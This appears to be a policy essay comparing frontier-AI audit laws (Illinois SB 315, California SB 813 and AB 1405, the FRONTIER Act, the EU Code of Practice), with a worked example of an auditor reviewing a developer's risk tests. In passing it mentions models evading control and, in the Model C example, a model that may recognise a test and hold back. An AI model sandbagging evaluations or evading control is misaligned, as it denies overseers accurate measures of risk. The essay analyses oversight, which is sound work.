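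The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, added a requirement for an outside audit. The requirement applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds,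 safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models, but the Act doesn't set the thresholds.

The rules for the audit are more specific:

- **Independence:** The company hires and pays the auditor, but cannot make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- **Competence:** The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.
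- **Access:** The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may forbid her to take notes or copies and require her to read the material on its premises.
- **Report:** The auditor states whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest.
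- **Publication:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.
- **Penalties:** A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue.

The ban on paying auditors based on their results is useful, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. Illinois doesn't even have Gujarat's limit on how many years in a row a firm can audit the same client. The state already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could have paid auditors from a fund raised the same way.

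### What an Illinois auditor could find

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue promises in its framework to test, before each release, how much a model helps novices plan the production of a dangerous virus. It also promises to switch on stronger safeguards before release if the novices complete at least 60 percent of the steps. In the year under audit, it releases three models, all with ordinary safeguards.

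| Invented model | When the company tested it | Share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 days before release | 48% |
| B | 6 days after release | 52% |
| C | 12 days before release, then again the next day | 62%, then 56% |

Model A is a simple case because the company tested it on time and the score was below the threshold. The company broke its promise by testing Model B late, although the result suggests it would have released the model anyway. The auditor can establish both facts from the test logs and the release date.

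Model C is harder to judge because the framework doesn't specify whether one score above 60 percent is enough to reach the threshold. The company averaged the model's two scores to get 59 percent and concluded that the model had not reached it. The auditor might find an email showing that a manager ordered the second test only after seeing the first result. She could report a material deviation or recommend that the company decide in advance how many tests to run. OpenAI faced a similar question about the wording of its framework when it tested Astra.

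The Act would give the auditor no basis for failing the company on the ground that 60 percent is too high. She also wouldn't have to find out whether the novices were trying hard, or whether the model had recognised the test and held back. Her audit is a compliance review, although the assessment of internal controls gives her some room to describe a badly run process.

The company might redact the scores, citing public safety, so a reader could learn that one test was late but not how close Model C had come to the threshold. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million over Model B and, if a court agreed that Model C was a second violation, up to $3 million more. The two maximums together equal 0.2 percent of the company's revenue. The Act gives the auditor no power to make the company withdraw Model C.

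### Would companies promise less?

The company could avoid the argument over Model C next year by changing its framework. It might promise stronger safeguards when tests "indicate a substantial increase in risk". If it published the new wording and a justification within 30 days, the next auditor would check the company against that wording.

This temptation grows with the number of specific promises. Suppose one company's framework contains 40 precise promises, and the company has a 5 percent chance of missing each one in a year. If the chances are independent, it has an 87 percent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A second company's framework contains 10 vague promises, each with a 1 percent chance of a clear breach, so its chance of at least one is about 10 percent. The second company will usually get the cleaner audit, even if the first is much more careful.

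The Illinois law limits this by requiring a company to cover all ten topics and publicly defend any material change, and by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The company can still cover the topics vaguely.

There is no good evidence yet that audit laws have caused companies to promise less. Anthropic dropped its central promise in February 2026, five months before Illinois required an audit. SB 53 had been in force since January, so legal risk may have played some part, but Anthropic cited competition. In April 2025, before any of these state laws existed, OpenAI had given itself more room to adjust its requirements. The Future of Life Institute found that newer frameworks are more complete, but some still lack numerical thresholds. This is roughly what one would expect from laws that list the topics a framework must cover without setting limits.

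A company can also separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate, voluntary policy. This lets a company try ambitious commitments without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But if a company did the same in Illinois, the audit might cover only the more cautious compliance framework, and readers would need to know which document the auditor had checked.

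### Are there any auditors?

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (May 2026), NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected to the bill's audit requirement because frontier AI safety had no recognised auditing standards, licensed auditors or agreed method. It argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk a penalty. NetChoice wanted the legislature to remove the requirement, or to study first whether anyone could carry out the audit.

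Part of this objection no longer applies. NetChoice criticized a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of risk to children, but the enacted duties on frameworks and audits contain neither. The enacted text does keep the phrase "meaningful human oversight," which is still vague.

The objection is also stronger for some kinds of audit than for others. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that AI evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor who had to decide whether a model was safe would run into both problems. An Illinois auditor mostly has to decide whether a company did what it said in writing it would do, and accountants already do this for grants and contracts. An accounting firm could bring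 in an evaluator for the technical parts, as Homewood and colleagues suggested, because the Act accepts experience of "contracting with" experts.

Companies also have some time to prepare, because the first audit duty begins almost 18 months after the signing of the Act. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies use this time to run a trial audit. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, which should give auditors a year's practice. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, but they treat implementation as a way to gather evidence for better rules. On this view, waiting for a mature auditing profession would be a mistake, because few people will train as auditors if no company is required to hire them.

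That seems right for compliance audits, though the first ones may be poor. In Illinois, the requirements to have a framework and to hire an auditor take effect on the same day, so an early audit would have little conduct to examine unless the auditor also considered what the company had done under other states' laws. Auditors could also interpret "substantially complied" differently until one of them, or a court, explains it.

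### Laws to create a supply of auditors

California has passed two laws that apply to the auditors instead of the developers. One of them, SB 813, creates a form of accreditation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and set procedures for suspending them.

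The law explicitly states that no company has to use these organisations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A company might still want an audit in case it is sued, because a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone selling or carrying out an audit covered by the law must be registered. Registered auditors must avoid interests that would impair their independence and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor. Registration shows only that an auditor has accepted these rules, while SB 813 deals with expertise.

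| Measure | What it would do about auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Approves expert auditors; no duty to use them | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Makes auditors register | Signed 9 September 2026; register due by 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia's study | Considers whether to license auditors | Enacted in 2026; report due on 1 November 2026 |
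| Great American AI Act | Has a federal centre certify auditors | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licenses auditors to judge the largest developers | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |

California's criteria are due the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and California's register follows a year later. An Illinois developer may therefore have to choose its first auditor before any state has approved any auditors.

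Virginia's original bill would have let a state agency license verifiers, according to VPAP (2026), a site that tracks the state's politics. Legislators turned it into a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what a licensing scheme would cost and which agency could run it. NetChoice wanted a similar study from Illinois. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

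Approving auditors won't by itself make them independent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*, which covers an earlier version of the bill, notes that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the approved bodies. Investigations can also be expensive. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. A small audit firm could hardly afford that, and one that accepts free access depends on the company it is investigating.

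The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compares the new auditors to the accountants who check large companies' books, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The threat of a similar collapse should make auditors more careful. But Illinois auditors check a developer's conduct largely against the developer's own promises, while accountants use standards that the company they are auditing didn't write.

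### A federal licence to judge adequacy

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed going further in a draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would require large developers to hire a verifier, certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to audit their compliance with the transparency rules. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also have restricted state laws for three years.

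The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require two kinds of check. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

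The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives verifiers a common but permissive test. If a model was expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would pass. Many people would find a 1 percent chance of such a disaster unacceptable, especially if they would get little of the benefit. Verifiers would also need to estimate the benefits and the risk, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

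The bill does more than Illinois to discourage lenient checking. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. But the bill makes NetChoice's objection harder to answer, because the first compliance audits would be due a year after enactment and the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules.

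The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own new audit duties, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois would accept a federal substitute if it required audits at least as strict as its own.

The bill may not get that far. It has been referred to two House committees (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its backers, wanted a committee session on it in September, with new wording on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

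### Europe's voluntary route to a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

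The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way for companies to meet their legal duties. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and campaigners. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

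Under the safety chapter, each signatory agrees to write a framework, define the levels of risk it will accept and send the European AI Office a report on each model. It also agrees to have qualified outside evaluators test the model. A company can skip the outside tests only if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

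The second exception deals with the shortage that worries NetChoice, but it could also weaken a company's incentive to search hard. Illinois has no such exception, and its auditors check whether a company kept its promises, while European evaluators test what a model can do. A developer operating in both places could pass one check and fail the other.

European penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so a developer that chooses a friendly evaluator risks having the Commission's experts repeat the test.

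### Is a compulsory audit still part of a voluntary scheme?

A large developer that does business in Illinois can't decline the audit, so the scheme as a whole is no longer voluntary. Much of its content is still voluntary, because the company chooses its thresholds and safeguards. Answering the five questions describes this mix better than labeling the scheme first-, second- or third-party.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, under the AI Act | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
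|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes and can change the rule** | The state lists topics; the company sets thresholds | The law sets duties; the Code sets the process; the company defines acceptable risk | The government sets minimum requirements; the company sets thresholds |
| **Checks** | An outside auditor, for compliance | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can investigate | An auditor for compliance; a licensed verifier for adequacy at the largest companies |
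| **Chooses and pays the checker** | The company | The company; the Commission can appoint its own experts | The company, which must pick a licensed verifier for adequacy |
| **Published** | A summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | A redacted compliance audit report |
| **After a failure** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day; possible suspension of a model |

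Illinois has in effect taken a first-party code and added an outside compliance review and a fourth-party penalty. This is not third-party certification, because each company writes most of its own standard. The Act's wording could confuse people, since the lead auditor signs the report "certifying the results of the audit". A company could truthfully advertise a certified audit even if nobody had certified its models as safe.

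SB 813 is much closer to the voluntary schemes in other industries, because California will approve assessors but developers won't have to use them. That may later become mandatory. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with California's two laws as groundwork for later requirements. If a legislature did require developers to use the approved assessors, it would have to decide whether the assessors should check a company against its own framework or against an outside standard.
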